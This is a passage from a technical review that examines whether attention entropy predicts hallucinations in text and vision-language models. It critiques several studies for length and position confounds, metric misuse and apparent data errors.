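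Adding entropy improved results by an average of 1.5 points for Phi-4, where entropy barely differed between right and wrong answers, but by only 0.8 for Llama, where it differed most. Perhaps outgoingness already captured most of the signal in Llama, or the classifier found useful combinations of heads in Phi-4 that do not show up in the averages. Some of the gain could also come from the ln N term, which gives the classifier information about length. The experiment shows that entropy adds a little to another attention statistic, but it does not test premise 4 because it did not include length or output entropy as features.

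### Worked solutions in mathematics

Math problems are useful for testing because a program can check the final answer. More and Pawar tested two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They counted a solution as a hallucination if its final answer was wrong, so the label covers ordinary arithmetic mistakes as well as invented facts.

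Their main measure is "temporal attention dispersion". At each token, they average the entropy of the heads in each layer, and then take the standard deviation across the L layers:

dispersion = √[ (1/L) × Σ (E_l − Ē)² ]

E_l is the mean head entropy in layer l, and Ē is the average of E_l over all layers. Despite its name, the formula measures how much the layers differ at a single token, not how entropy changes from token to token. If a two-layer model has entropies of 1 and 3 nats at every token, its dispersion is always 1, although neither entropy changes. If both layers instead go from 2 nats at one token to 4 at the next, the dispersion is 0 at both tokens, even though attention has become much flatter.

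More and Pawar trained a classifier on four attention features: the average of this measure over the solution, the mean and maximum attention entropy, and one other. They compared it with a classifier trained on the mean and maximum output entropy and the probability of the whole output.

| Test | Output features (AUROC) | Attention features (AUROC) | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 0.690 | 0.699 | 0.009 |
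| MATH-500, 1.5B model | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| MATH-500, 3B model | 0.582 | 0.658 | 0.076 |

Attention features did better than output features in all three tests, and a classifier that used both did best in the 3B test. This is some support for premise 4, since attention apparently carried information that the output features did not. But the attention features were weak detectors, and the largest gain came where the output features were only slightly better than guessing. The results also do not show how well dispersion works without the other attention features.

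The largest gain, 0.076, comes from only 254 solutions. More and Pawar report a 95% confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.095, which they obtained by splitting the same solutions into training and test sets in 50 different ways. The interval therefore mainly reflects variation between splits, not the uncertainty from having so few problems. With 254 solutions, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.035 at best, when half of them are wrong. The gain is encouraging but much less certain than the interval suggests. Their program also failed to match up the steps in some MATH-500 solutions, which could have biased the sample if those solutions were more often wrong.

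More and Pawar take the opposite signs of the coefficients for maximum and mean entropy in the 3B classifier as evidence that spikes in entropy accompany a breakdown in reasoning. Opposite signs do make the classifier sensitive to the gap between the maximum and the mean, which a spike would widen. But the maximum also tends to grow with length, so the gap could widen without any breakdown.

Dispersion could also depend on length. If entropy rises with length in the bottom layers while attention sinks keep it low in higher ones, the difference between layers will grow with solution length, whether or not the solution is correct.

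Solution length is a plausible alternative explanation for the gains, because hard problems tend to need longer solutions and to produce more mistakes. More and Pawar did not include length in either classifier. Adding the number of tokens to both would show how much of attention entropy's advantage remains.

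## Tests with growing contexts and long outputs

The attention-collapse hypothesis is about what happens as text accumulates, so comparing finished answers tests it only indirectly. A few studies have measured attention as the text grew. The most ambitious of these, *Shadows in the Attention*, introduced the causal version of the hypothesis.

### Fifteen rounds of added context

The researchers tested six models from the Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA questions. In round 0, the prompt contained only the question. Each of the next 15 rounds added a snippet of text and kept the earlier ones, which lengthened the prompt rather than the model's output.

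GPT-4o wrote the snippets and people edited them. "Relevant" context was mostly accurate information about the question, with a few subtle errors. The paper describes "irrelevant" context inconsistently, once as misleading material designed to elicit hallucinations and once as true facts unrelated to the question. The difference matters because a model that repeats a planted falsehood is using its context rather than being distracted by unrelated facts.

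Three automatic checks labelled the answers, and an answer counted as hallucinated if any one of them flagged it:

- its similarity in meaning to the best reference answer, measured by BERTScore, was below 0.7
- it contained a number, name or technical term that the reference answers lacked
- a language-inference model found no entailment between it and any reference answer

This rule is very strict. A correct answer that adds one true date fails the second check. If each check wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers, independently of the others, the three together would flag 49%.

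The researchers then compared each model's internal state after every round with its state at round 0. They measured the change in attention entropy, the distance between the hidden states, and two kinds of difference between the attention weights. For Llama3-8B with relevant context, attention entropy was 0.62 nats higher than at round 0 after one snippet and 1.46 nats higher after fifteen. It rose in the other five models too. The table gives results at round 15 for four models.

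| Model | Entropy rise, relevant context (nats) | Entropy rise, irrelevant context (nats) | Hallucination rate, relevant | Hallucination rate, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.03 | 1.64 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-7B | 2.32 | 1.97 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 1.57 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The researchers conclude that hallucination and internal drift grow together and level off after five to seven rounds. They argue that attention then "locks" and hallucinations become hard to correct. These conclusions can be checked in several ways using the paper's tables, but the paper doesn't include those checks.

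### Rising entropy or longer prompts

The entropy figures are not normalised for length, even though the number of visible tokens grew by design.

The shape of the increase also suggests an effect of length. Llama3-8B's entropy rose by a similar amount each time the number of snippets tripled: 0.36 nats from round 1 to round 3, 0.35 from round 3 to round 9, and 0.32 from round 5 to round 15. A quantity that depends on the logarithm of length grows this way. It appears to level off without any threshold because each new snippet is a smaller fraction of the text.

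The published tables omit the entropy at round 0, so they don't show whether attention also became flatter relative to the available text. Suppose a question has 20 tokens and each snippet has 40. The maximum entropy then rises from ln 20, or 3.00 nats, to ln 620, or 6.43. If Llama3-8B started at 2 nats, a rise of 1.46 would lower its normalised entropy from 0.67 to 0.54. If it started at 1 nat, the same rise would increase its normalised entropy from 0.33 to 0.38.

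Comparing the two kinds of context is more informative, because both had the same number of snippets. After one snippet, the results fit the hypothesis. In Falcon3-7B, for example, irrelevant context produced a slightly larger rise in entropy than relevant context (1.19 nats against 1.12) and more hallucinations (0.92 against 0.82). By round 3 the entropy difference had reversed, and it stayed reversed. At round 15, every model in the table had a higher hallucination rate with irrelevant context but a smaller rise in entropy. If flatter attention drove hallucination, entropy should have risen more with irrelevant context.

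Hallucination rates also did not track entropy within a single condition. With relevant context, Llama3-8B's published rate was 0.90 at both round 1 and round 15, although the rise in its entropy more than doubled between those rounds.

### The locking threshold

The evidence for "locking" comes mainly from Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of weights differ. It is the mean of the two sets' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their average. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0, when the sets are identical, to ln 2 (about 0.693), when no position has weight in both.

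The measure's maximum is about 0.69, but the researchers treat convergence at that value as the threshold beyond which hallucinations solidify. The paper gives the measure's range as 0 to 1, which is correct only for logarithms to base 2, and this may be why they took the maximum for a finding. The values were already between 0.673 and 0.680 after one snippet, or 97–98% of the maximum, and were about 0.691 after fifteen. They barely differed between model families, even though the families' entropy and hidden states changed by quite different amounts.

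The method can produce such values even when what a model attends to doesn't change. For example, suppose the four tokens "The Nile rises in" have attention weights of 0.07, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.20, and the model completely ignores four tokens of context added in front of them. To compare sets of different lengths, the researchers padded the shorter one with near-zero values at the end.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
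|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, padded | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If padding moves the original tokens to new positions but the model attends to the same words in the same proportions, its attention entropy is unchanged. The divergence is 0.693, however, because no position has weight in both attention rows. Padding also affects the divergence when the original tokens stay in place. If a head attends evenly to all available tokens, the divergence is 0.53 when the text becomes ten times as long and 0.67 when it becomes a hundred times as long.

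Attention sinks make it harder to attribute the published values to attention itself. If the first token received 0.6 of the attention both before and after tokens were added, the divergence could not exceed 0.28, however much the other weights changed. Values near 0.69 would require even the sink to be misaligned. That could happen if the researchers flattened each model's whole table of attention weights into one list, because adding tokens would shift nearly every entry. This is a guess, because they do not state how they combined tokens, heads and layers.

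The other measure behind the threshold is the Spearman rank correlation between the attention weights before and after. It approached zero over the rounds, which the researchers interpret as a rapid reshaping of attention. With irrelevant context, however, the correlations for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B match to four decimal places in all seven published rounds. Two models of different sizes are unlikely to rank hundreds of tokens so similarly, but they do split text into the same tokens. The correlation's magnitude also fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of snippets, from −0.0288 at round 3 to −0.0100 at round 9. The correlation therefore seems to reflect little besides the length of the text.

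If so, it also provides a rough estimate of length. The values suggest that the irrelevant context was nearly 30% longer than the relevant one at round 15, which would raise its maximum entropy by about 0.25 nats. Its measured entropy was still 0.3 to 0.4 nats lower, so adjusting for length would make the comparison less favourable to the hypothesis.

The researchers also report a correlation of −0.66 between the convergence of these measures and how easily hallucinations could be corrected, but they describe no experiment in which they tried to correct a model.

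### Doubts about the hallucination rates

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, but every published hallucination rate is a multiple of 0.02, which fits a sample of 50 questions. The full set could not give a rate of exactly 0.9000, since 735 hallucinated answers would give 0.8996 and 736 would give 0.9009. With 50 questions, a rate of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.04, and the rise for Falcon3-7B from 0.82 to 0.90 with relevant context would amount to four more hallucinated answers. That model's rate reached 0.98 in between, so the growth was not monotonic, contrary to the abstract.

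Some rows for Llama3-8B also duplicate those for Qwen2.5-1.5B, probably because of a copying error. At rounds 7 and 15, all ten figures for text quality and hallucination are the same for both models, and at rounds 9 and 11 almost all are. The text also gives Llama3-8B a hallucination rate of about 0.94 at round 15, whereas the table has 0.90. The later hallucination figures for this model, including its row in the table above, are therefore unreliable.

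The quality scores are a more serious reason for doubt, because by round 9 at least five of the six models had identical average BERTScores of 0.8228 with relevant context and 0.8119 with irrelevant context. Five models would not write answers that matched so closely. Falcon3-7B's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, also fell from 0.120 at round 1 to 0.018 at round 15. If the reference answer had ten words and the scored text contained five of them in order, a score of 0.018 would mean the scored text was about 560 words long.

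Both patterns would make sense if the scored "answers" included the prompt, an easy mistake because generation software often returns the prompt and answer together. The scored text would get longer with every snippet, which would lower ROUGE-L. Common implementations of BERTScore truncate text to about 512 tokens, so once the context filled that space, every model would get the same score. The hallucination labels would then reflect GPT-4o's snippets as much as the models' answers. A rate of 1.00 with irrelevant context would be almost certain, because unrelated text is full of names that the reference answers lack. Only the original code and outputs could confirm this explanation.

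The remaining finding is that raw attention entropy rises as a prompt gets longer, which is expected because its maximum also rises. Even with sound labels, the design could not show that flatter attention causes hallucination, because each round changed both the length and the content of the prompt.

### Entropy while small models answer

Adeseye and colleagues came closer to testing the original hypothesis by measuring the attention entropy of each token as a model wrote its own answer. Four small models answered 790 TruthfulQA questions, always choosing the most probable next token. In all four models, attention entropy was higher in the last fifth of the answers than in the first fifth, which the researchers call "a universal trend across architectures".

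They did not normalise it, but they give the average prompt and answer lengths, which allow a rough correction. The midpoints of the first and last fifths of an answer are 10% and 90% of the way through it. For Llama 3.2 1B, with an average prompt of 46 tokens and an average answer of 360, about 82 tokens are available at the first midpoint and 370 at the second.

| Model | Entropy, first fifth (nats) | Entropy, last fifth (nats) | Normalised, first fifth | Normalised, last fifth |
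|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.45 | 2.12 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.53 | 2.25 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.05 | 2.62 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.77 | 2.05 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Relative to the available text, the models no longer share a trend. Attention became slightly flatter in one, hardly changed in another and became more concentrated in two. These figures use average lengths, and answer lengths surely varied, so the small differences mean little. But the figures do suggest that in answers of ordinary length, most of the rise in raw entropy comes from having more tokens to attend to.

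Output entropy fell over the course of the answer in the Llama and DeepSeek models but rose in the Gemma and Qwen models. Attention spread over more tokens in both groups, whether the models became more or less certain of the next token.

This study had most of what is needed to test premise 3. Two people independently judged whether each answer was truthful, and they agreed on 88% of the answers. But the paper compares attention entropy only between whole models, not between truthful and untruthful answers from the same model. It reports that Gemma had both the highest attention entropy and the highest share of hallucinations in some categories. With four models that differ in design, training and answer length, such a match could easily be a coincidence. The paper also reports that DeepSeek had the lowest average attention entropy, but its table gives 1.90 nats for DeepSeek and 1.81 for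 Llama.

### Fading attention to the prompt

Other researchers study how much attention the prompt still receives during long outputs. A model that stops attending to its instructions might well fail to follow them, and it might invent details if it stops attending to a document.

Some decline in attention to the prompt is unavoidable as the output grows, even when the model is working correctly. If a head attends evenly to P prompt tokens and t generated tokens, the prompt gets P / (P + t) of the attention. A 100-token prompt gets half after 100 generated tokens and a tenth after 900. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, describes this as a geometric consequence of a growing context.

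Attention to the prompt can decline without changing attention entropy, because entropy does not depend on which tokens receive the weight. An attention sink can also hide the decline. If a head always gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token, the prompt's total share never falls below 0.6. But if the head spreads the rest evenly, the other 99 tokens of a 100-token prompt together receive only about 0.04 by the time the text reaches 1,001 tokens.

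Xiang therefore considers attention weights an unreliable guide to the prompt's influence, and measured that influence directly. Xiang placed the same human-written passage after two different prompts and compared the model's hidden states along the passage, so any difference had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank in proportion to t raised to a power between −0.55 and −0.7, so ten times as much text reduced it by a factor of 3.5 to 5. It shrank more slowly in untrained models of the same design.

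To test the cause, Xiang raised the prompt tokens' attention scores enough to cancel the dilution. Early in training, this stopped the decay, which is fairly strong evidence that dilution makes the prompt's direct influence fade. A milder boost made models follow instructions better but predict text slightly worse, and it also made them echo the instructions.

The study did not measure factual accuracy, so these results do not show that fading attention leads to false statements. In normal use, the model's own output also carries information about the prompt. A model answering in French can continue in French because its last sentence was French, even if the instruction no longer has much direct influence.

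Yang and colleagues studied long summaries and found that, in most of the models they tested, attention moved towards the model's own output as the summary grew. Dilution explains only part of this shift. The summaries were at most 30% as long as the documents, so attention spread evenly over both would give a finished summary no more than about 23% of the total.

### The Fatigue Index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, combine fading attention to the prompt with two other signals to monitor a model as it writes. "Cognitive fatigue" is their name for a gradual loss of coherence and reliability during long outputs, and they stress that it is only an analogy. At each step they measure:

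- A, the attention that the last layer gives to the first 64 tokens of the prompt, averaged over heads
- E, the output entropy
- D, the distance between the current hidden state and the hidden state at the end of the prompt

They convert each signal into a penalty from 0 to 1 and add the penalties with fixed weights:

Fatigue Index = 0.40 × (attention penalty) + 0.35 × (entropy penalty) + 0.25 × (drift penalty)

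The attention penalty is 1 − A. The entropy penalty is zero while output entropy E is in a "healthy" band from 3.8 to 5.0 and rises on either side, with a value of (3.8 − E) / 3.8 below the band. The drift penalty is D divided by a fixed cap. If A is 0.1, E is 1.9 and D is half the cap, the penalties are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. After weighting, they add up to an index of 0.36 + 0.175 + 0.125 = 0.66.

The index does not include attention entropy, so it cannot show whether attention flattens. It also targets repetition rather than hallucination or factual drift. The main experiments measured repetition in 27,405 outputs of up to 120 tokens from OPT-2.7B, an older open-weight model. The rank correlation between the index and repetition was 0.82 to 0.86 over the whole output, but only 0.38 to 0.43 when Marwah and colleagues used just the first 20 tokens. The index is therefore much better at detecting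 repetition than at predicting it early.

On one of the three datasets, they also tested how well each signal identified the most repetitive quarter of outputs.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fatigue Index | 0.976 |
| Output entropy | 0.954 |
| Hidden-state drift | 0.929 |
| Attention to the prompt | 0.307 |

Output entropy accounted for nearly all of the detection, as one would expect with repetitive loops. Attention scored 0.307, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had counted low attention to the prompt as a sign of fatigue, so this score apparently means that attention to the prompt was higher in the repetitive outputs than in the others. They still gave attention the largest weight in the index because, they argued, it governs how well a model follows instructions, which they did not test.

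The attention penalty probably had little effect because it barely varied. The average index levels off near 0.94, which is possible only if attention to the prompt averages 0.15 or less. Figures in an earlier version of the paper by Marwah and colleagues show values below 0.01 for attention to the prompt. If the index used those values, the penalty was always almost 1 and added a nearly constant 0.40 to the index.

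That would also affect the alarm, which turns on when the index exceeds 0.50 and off when it drops below 0.40. If attention always added 0.40, the index would hardly ever fall low enough to turn the alarm off. The researchers report that using two thresholds reduced how often the alarm switched on or off by more than 91%, but part of that reduction may come from the alarm staying on.

The healthy band for output entropy is questionable too. All nine models in the paper had an average output entropy below 3.8, and the instruction-tuned StableLM Zephyr 3B averaged about 1.0. A typical token from that model would get an entropy penalty of 0.74 even if its output was fine. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge that the band may need adjusting for each model. They also state that the index does not cover hallucination or factual errors.

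### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured attention entropy at every token of long factual text and compared it with labels for individual claims. Existing studies each cover part of this. More and Pawar computed entropy at each step but reduced it to a few numbers per solution, and they list invented facts in open-ended answers as still untested. Yang and colleagues scored individual facts by their position in a summary, but they measured where attention went rather than how widely it spread.

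Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) ran the closest study, *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*. They had models write biographies and descriptions of cities, films, inventions and other subjects, then used GPT-4o to split the text into claims and label each one as supported or unsupported. They trained a small transformer to predict these labels from the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and the attention that each token gave to the few tokens just before it, in every head and layer.

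On biographies written by Mistral 7B, this detector achieved an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.66, compared with 0.42 for average output entropy. Guessing would score 0.29, because 29% of the claims were unsupported. On a separate set of biographies, a detector given both attention and probabilities scored 0.64, while one given only hidden states scored 0.58.

Attention weights therefore seem to carry information about which claims in a long answer are false, but this result does not show whether attention is flatter in false claims. The detector worked best when it received attention to only two to five previous tokens, far too few to show how widely a head spreads its attention over a long text. It also learned its own combination of thousands of weights, so false claims could go with flatter attention in some heads and sharper attention in others. Shelmanov and colleagues have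 already produced the texts and claim labels needed for a direct test. Adding each token's position and each head's entropy at that token would show whether attention is flatter in false claims than in true ones at the same point in an answer.

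## Attention spread over an image

Models that describe images offer a cleaner test of attention entropy than models that only read text. A vision-language model divides an image into patches and turns each into a token, and the number of patches stays the same as the description gets longer. LLaVA-1.5, the open-weight model used in many of these studies, has 576 patches, so the entropy of its attention over them can't exceed ln 576, or 6.36 nats. If attention over the image flattens late in a description, the cause can't be an increase in the maximum possible entropy.

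Errors are also easier to label. Most of these studies use photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have marked the objects. They compare each object the model mentions with the marked ones. If the model mentions a dog and the photograph has none, "dog" is an object hallucination. The label applies to one word at a known position, whereas most tests on text label whole answers.

### The amount of attention and its spread

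The total attention to an image falls as the generated text grows, even though the set of image patches is fixed. *IKOD* (2025) found that this total fell by 26% to 80% between the start and the end of a description in the eight models it measured. *Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) found that it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of generated tokens, which is expected because the image and the growing text share one softmax.

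The total attention a model gives an image can fall while the spread of that attention stays the same. For example, a model might attend evenly to the same 20 patches early and late in its description, but give the image less total attention late in the description.

| | Early token | Late token |
|---|---|---|
| Total attention to the image | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Weight on each of the 20 patches | 0.020 | 0.005 |
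| Entropy, weights rescaled to sum to 1 (nats) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Entropy, weights not rescaled (nats) | 1.56 | 0.53 |

Rescaling the patch weights to sum to 1 correctly shows that the spread has not changed. Without rescaling, the drop in their total looks like a sharp concentration of attention.

### Spread over patches

Li and colleagues, in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared the patch entropy of real and hallucinated objects, mainly in descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. Hallucinated objects had higher entropy on average (p < 0.01). The model's attention was concentrated on a computer that it correctly mentioned, but scattered across the image when it invented a potted plant. The distribution of entropy had one peak for real objects, but two peaks and a long tail for hallucinated ones. This may mean that only some hallucinations occur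 when attention is spread out.

Hallucinated objects clustered late in the descriptions, where total attention to the image was low. Hallucinations were much more common among the 30% of tokens with the least attention to the image.

The entropy formula averages the attention weights across heads without rescaling them. The lower total attention late in a description should therefore have reduced the entropy of hallucinated objects, yet it was higher. This strengthens the result as support for premise 3, that flatter attention goes with false content. But because the formula averages the heads before computing entropy, the difference could also come from disagreement between heads. The comparison also pools objects from all positions. If attention over the image becomes flatter late in a description for both real and invented objects, the pooled averages would differ in the same way.

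*Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) likewise reports diffuse patch attention for hallucinated tokens and concentrated attention for faithful ones. But in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), Mann, Xia and colleagues found no relationship between patch entropy and correctness when they tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The correlation over 3,090 samples was −0.012 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024). A classifier given 11 attention features was right only 52–55% of the time. Agreement between ten sampled answers correlated much more strongly with correctness, at 0.429.

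Nearly all of these samples were questions with short answers, such as whether an object is present or how many there are, and only 90 were open-ended. In long descriptions, flat attention and hallucination may be linked mostly because both are more common late in the text. If so, the link should be weak in one-word answers, where position hardly varies, which is consistent with the null result. Pooling several kinds of question could also have hidden a relationship within one of them.

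### Spread over objects

Patch entropy also depends on the size of what the model attends to. If a sofa fills 200 patches and the model attends evenly to all of them, patch entropy is 5.30 nats, even though they all belong to one object. If the model splits its attention evenly between four patches on four unrelated objects, patch entropy is only 1.39 nats.

*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo et al., 2026) deals with this by measuring spread over kinds of object. A separate segmentation model labels every patch, for example as sofa, dog or floor. The method rescales the patches' attention weights to sum to 1 and adds them up within each class. It then computes the entropy of those totals and divides it by the logarithm of the number of classes, which gives a score from 0 to 1. The sofa example now scores 0, and the four-object example scores 0.60 if the image contains ten classes.

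In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hallucinated objects tended to have higher scores than real ones, most clearly in the middle layers. Song and colleagues illustrate this pattern with two photographs. For detection, they combine the score with the total attention to the image:

reliability = total attention to the image × (1 − object entropy)

They average this over heads and the middle 40% of layers, and tested it on descriptions of 1,000 COCO photographs written by the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. Multiplying by total attention brings back the problem that rescaling solved. With an object entropy of 0.2, reliability falls from 0.32 to 0.08 when total attention falls from 0.40 to 0.10, as it might for any object mentioned late in a description. A detector built this way could do well on COCO even if the entropy contributed little.

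Object entropy also doesn't measure whether the attended object is the one the model names. A model that attends only to the sofa while writing "dog" gets an entropy of 0, the best possible score. Since the segmentation model already labels the objects in the image, a natural baseline is to check whether any of them is labeled "dog".

### Comparing objects at the same position

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) showed that pooling attention across positions in a description can be badly misleading, though it measured total attention to the image rather than its spread. Earlier work, such as *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), had used low attention to the image as a sign of hallucination. Zohrabi and colleagues collected descriptions of 5,000 COCO photographs by LLaVA-1.5-7B and averaged the attention to the 20 most attended patches in layers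 5 to 18. Real objects received more attention than hallucinated ones overall, but at most individual positions in the description, hallucinated objects received as much or more.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true.

| | Real objects | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the image, early mentions | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Attention to the image, late mentions | 0.10 | 0.12 |
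| Share of mentions that come early | 80% | 20% |
| Average attention to the image | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Hallucinated objects get less attention to the image on average only because most of them appear late in the output, when that attention is low for every word.

Repetition is another confound. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object than when they mention it again, and they repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) also found similar attention for both, but only real objects could be decoded from the model's internal representations of the attended patches.

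Attention in individual heads still carried some information about hallucination. Zohrabi and colleagues trained a detector on each head's attention, the model's output confidence, and each word's position and repetition, then used it to filter or edit descriptions. On average, 19.4% of the resulting descriptions contained a hallucinated object. The share rose to 22.0% without the head-level attention features and to 36.1% without position and repetition.

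### Context or length

*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* argues that models hallucinate late in a description because they have run out of objects they can recognise but still have to produce a complete description, not because of length itself. The researchers asked three models to describe 500 COCO photographs. Hallucinations came earlier in the description when each photograph was cropped to about a third of its area. They also came earlier when the prompt already contained two sentences about the image and asked for other details, and each additional sentence moved them earlier still. Zhao and colleagues found a similar explanation for biographies.

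The cropping experiment is better evidence than the one that adds sentences to the prompt. Added sentences lengthen the text, so a hallucination can come earlier in the output without coming earlier in the text as a whole. For example, if the added sentences take 40 tokens and the first invented object moves from token 90 of the output to token 60, 10 more tokens precede it than before. Cropping adds no text, so dilution by earlier words cannot explain the shift.

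The researchers link this to dispersed attention because, within one description, the attention maps for two hallucinated objects were more alike than the maps for two real ones. Similar maps are not necessarily diffuse, however, since two maps fixed on the same single patch would be identical and have an entropy of 0. Across five different prompts for the same photograph, about 70% of hallucinated mentions were of objects that appeared in more than one response. The errors therefore depend heavily on the image's content and are less arbitrary than the confabulations that Farquhar and colleagues describe.

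### A test for the length confound

*Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) directly tested whether an attention signal was only a proxy for length. The study used Qwen3-VL, in versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and GLM-4.6V-Flash, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. The models answered 300 questions each from MathVista (mathematics with diagrams), HallusionBench (misleading images) and MMMU_Pro (expert-level science and engineering). Two people drew boxes around the parts of each image needed to answer the question.

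Total attention to the image fell by 65% to 91% between the first word of reasoning and the last word of the answer, depending on the model and benchmark. Attention to the boxed evidence fell by 57% to 91%. In the Qwen models, a larger share of the remaining attention went to the evidence. For the smaller Qwen model on HallusionBench, total attention fell from 0.125 to 0.044 and attention to the evidence fell from 0.015 to 0.007, so the evidence's share rose from about 12% to 16%. The amount of attention to an image can therefore fall while its concentration rises.

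To summarise each response, Raghu and Pandev measured attention to the image at five points in the reasoning and computed the area under the resulting curve. Long responses could have a low value simply because their text dilutes attention more. If the measure were only a proxy for length, they reasoned, it should add nothing once a classifier also knows the length. They checked this in several steps:

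1. They correlated the measure with response length. The correlation was −0.43 overall and ranged from −0.41 to −0.59 for individual models.
2. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict whether an answer was correct from length and image attention together. They trained it on one benchmark and tested it on another. With six such pairs for each of three models, this made 18 transfers, and they repeated each with ten different splits of the data.
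3. They shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling image attention did more damage than shuffling length in 10 of the 18 transfers.
4. They checked the direction of the effect. In 148 of the 180 fitted classifiers, more attention to the image predicted a correct answer when length was held fixed.

They conclude that image attention is related to length but not interchangeable with it. The design is good because it puts length in the same classifier as the attention signal and tests on a different benchmark. But the result is weaker than it sounds. Ten out of 18 is barely more than half, and the 180 classifiers are far from independent because they reuse the same questions.

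The control also assumes that the effect of length is linear, whereas attention to an image falls roughly as 1 divided by length. If attention followed that rule exactly, it would contain no information except length, yet its correlation with length across four responses of 100, 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens would be only −0.65, close to the strongest one in the study. A linear term for length would not remove this relationship, so attention could appear to contribute independently. Adding the logarithm and the inverse of length to the classifier, or comparing only responses of similar length, would make the test much stricter.

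Raghu and Pandev also tested adding image attention to output entropy. This raised the AUROC in only 4 of the 18 transfers and lowered it on average for all three models. One reason is that the relationship between image attention and errors depended on the task. Wrong answers came with less attention to the image throughout the reasoning on HallusionBench, but started with more on MathVista. A model solving a geometry problem may need to read the diagram only once before working with symbols.

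Other results support this dependence on the task. In *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen3-VL-8B's attention on 2,000 reasoning problems and found that, in the later stages, incorrect reasoning kept more attention on the image than correct reasoning did. A detector that flagged low attention to the image would therefore have favoured the wrong answers.

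### Reliance on the model's own text

Los Alamos National Laboratory has promoted a hallucination detector that measures how much a model attends to the words it has already written. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, call these words "prelim" tokens and the measure the Prelim Attention Score. When the model mentions an object, they add up the attention weights on all previously generated tokens and average the sum over the heads of the first layer. They treat a high score as a sign of hallucination, which they attribute to the model guessing from its own text when it cannot interpret the image.

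The score's average AUROC was 0.850 across three 7-billion-parameter models and two sets of photographs, compared with 0.674 for output entropy and 0.803 for attention to the image. The score does not measure spread. In one example, attention from a hallucinated object to the earlier text was concentrated on a few tokens, while attention from a real object was more dispersed, the opposite of what premise 3 predicts.

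The score also rises with position almost automatically. Suppose the image and instructions take 620 tokens and a head attends evenly to everything. Its score is 0.03 after 20 generated tokens and 0.24 after 200, whatever the model is describing. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues did not compare the score with position, but one of their checks suggests that position may affect the results. In the first layer, low attention to the instructions detected hallucinations as well as high attention to the generated text did (0.847 and 0.848), and low attention to the start-of-sequence token reached 0.835. They attribute this to softmax, because more attention to one group of tokens leaves less for the others. A growing text would also lower all the other totals together.

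*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison, using six models and 5,000 COCO photographs.

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Output entropy | 0.719 |
| Position of the word | 0.797 |
| Position divided by description length | 0.805 |
| Prelim Attention Score | 0.812 |
| Attention to the image, middle layers | 0.813 |

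Position alone did nearly as well as either attention measure. To test whether the measures depended on position, the researchers took objects from the fifth sentence onwards and deleted all the sentences before them, which sharply lowered the scores. In a second test, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which removed the content but kept the objects' positions roughly the same. The comparison implied that position accounted for about 93% of the drop in the image-attention score and 98% of the drop in the Prelim Attention Score.

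In LLaVA-1.5-13B, replacing the photograph with a blank grey image barely affected how well the two attention measures detected hallucinations, so the measures evidently depended little on what the photograph showed. When the prompt asked the same model to list the smallest and least obvious objects first, hallucinations came earlier and both measures fell to nearly chance. In some newer models, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, however, attention to the image detected hallucinations 4 to 5 points better than position did, so it may carry more information in those models.

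*Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026) relays the laboratory's announcement, which says that a score close to zero means a hallucination is less likely and suggests eventual uses in medical imaging and engineering diagrams. But the first object in any description will have a score close to zero, because the model has hardly written anything yet. If a radiology report opened with an invented finding, the low score would wrongly indicate that a hallucination was unlikely.

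### Redirecting attention to the image

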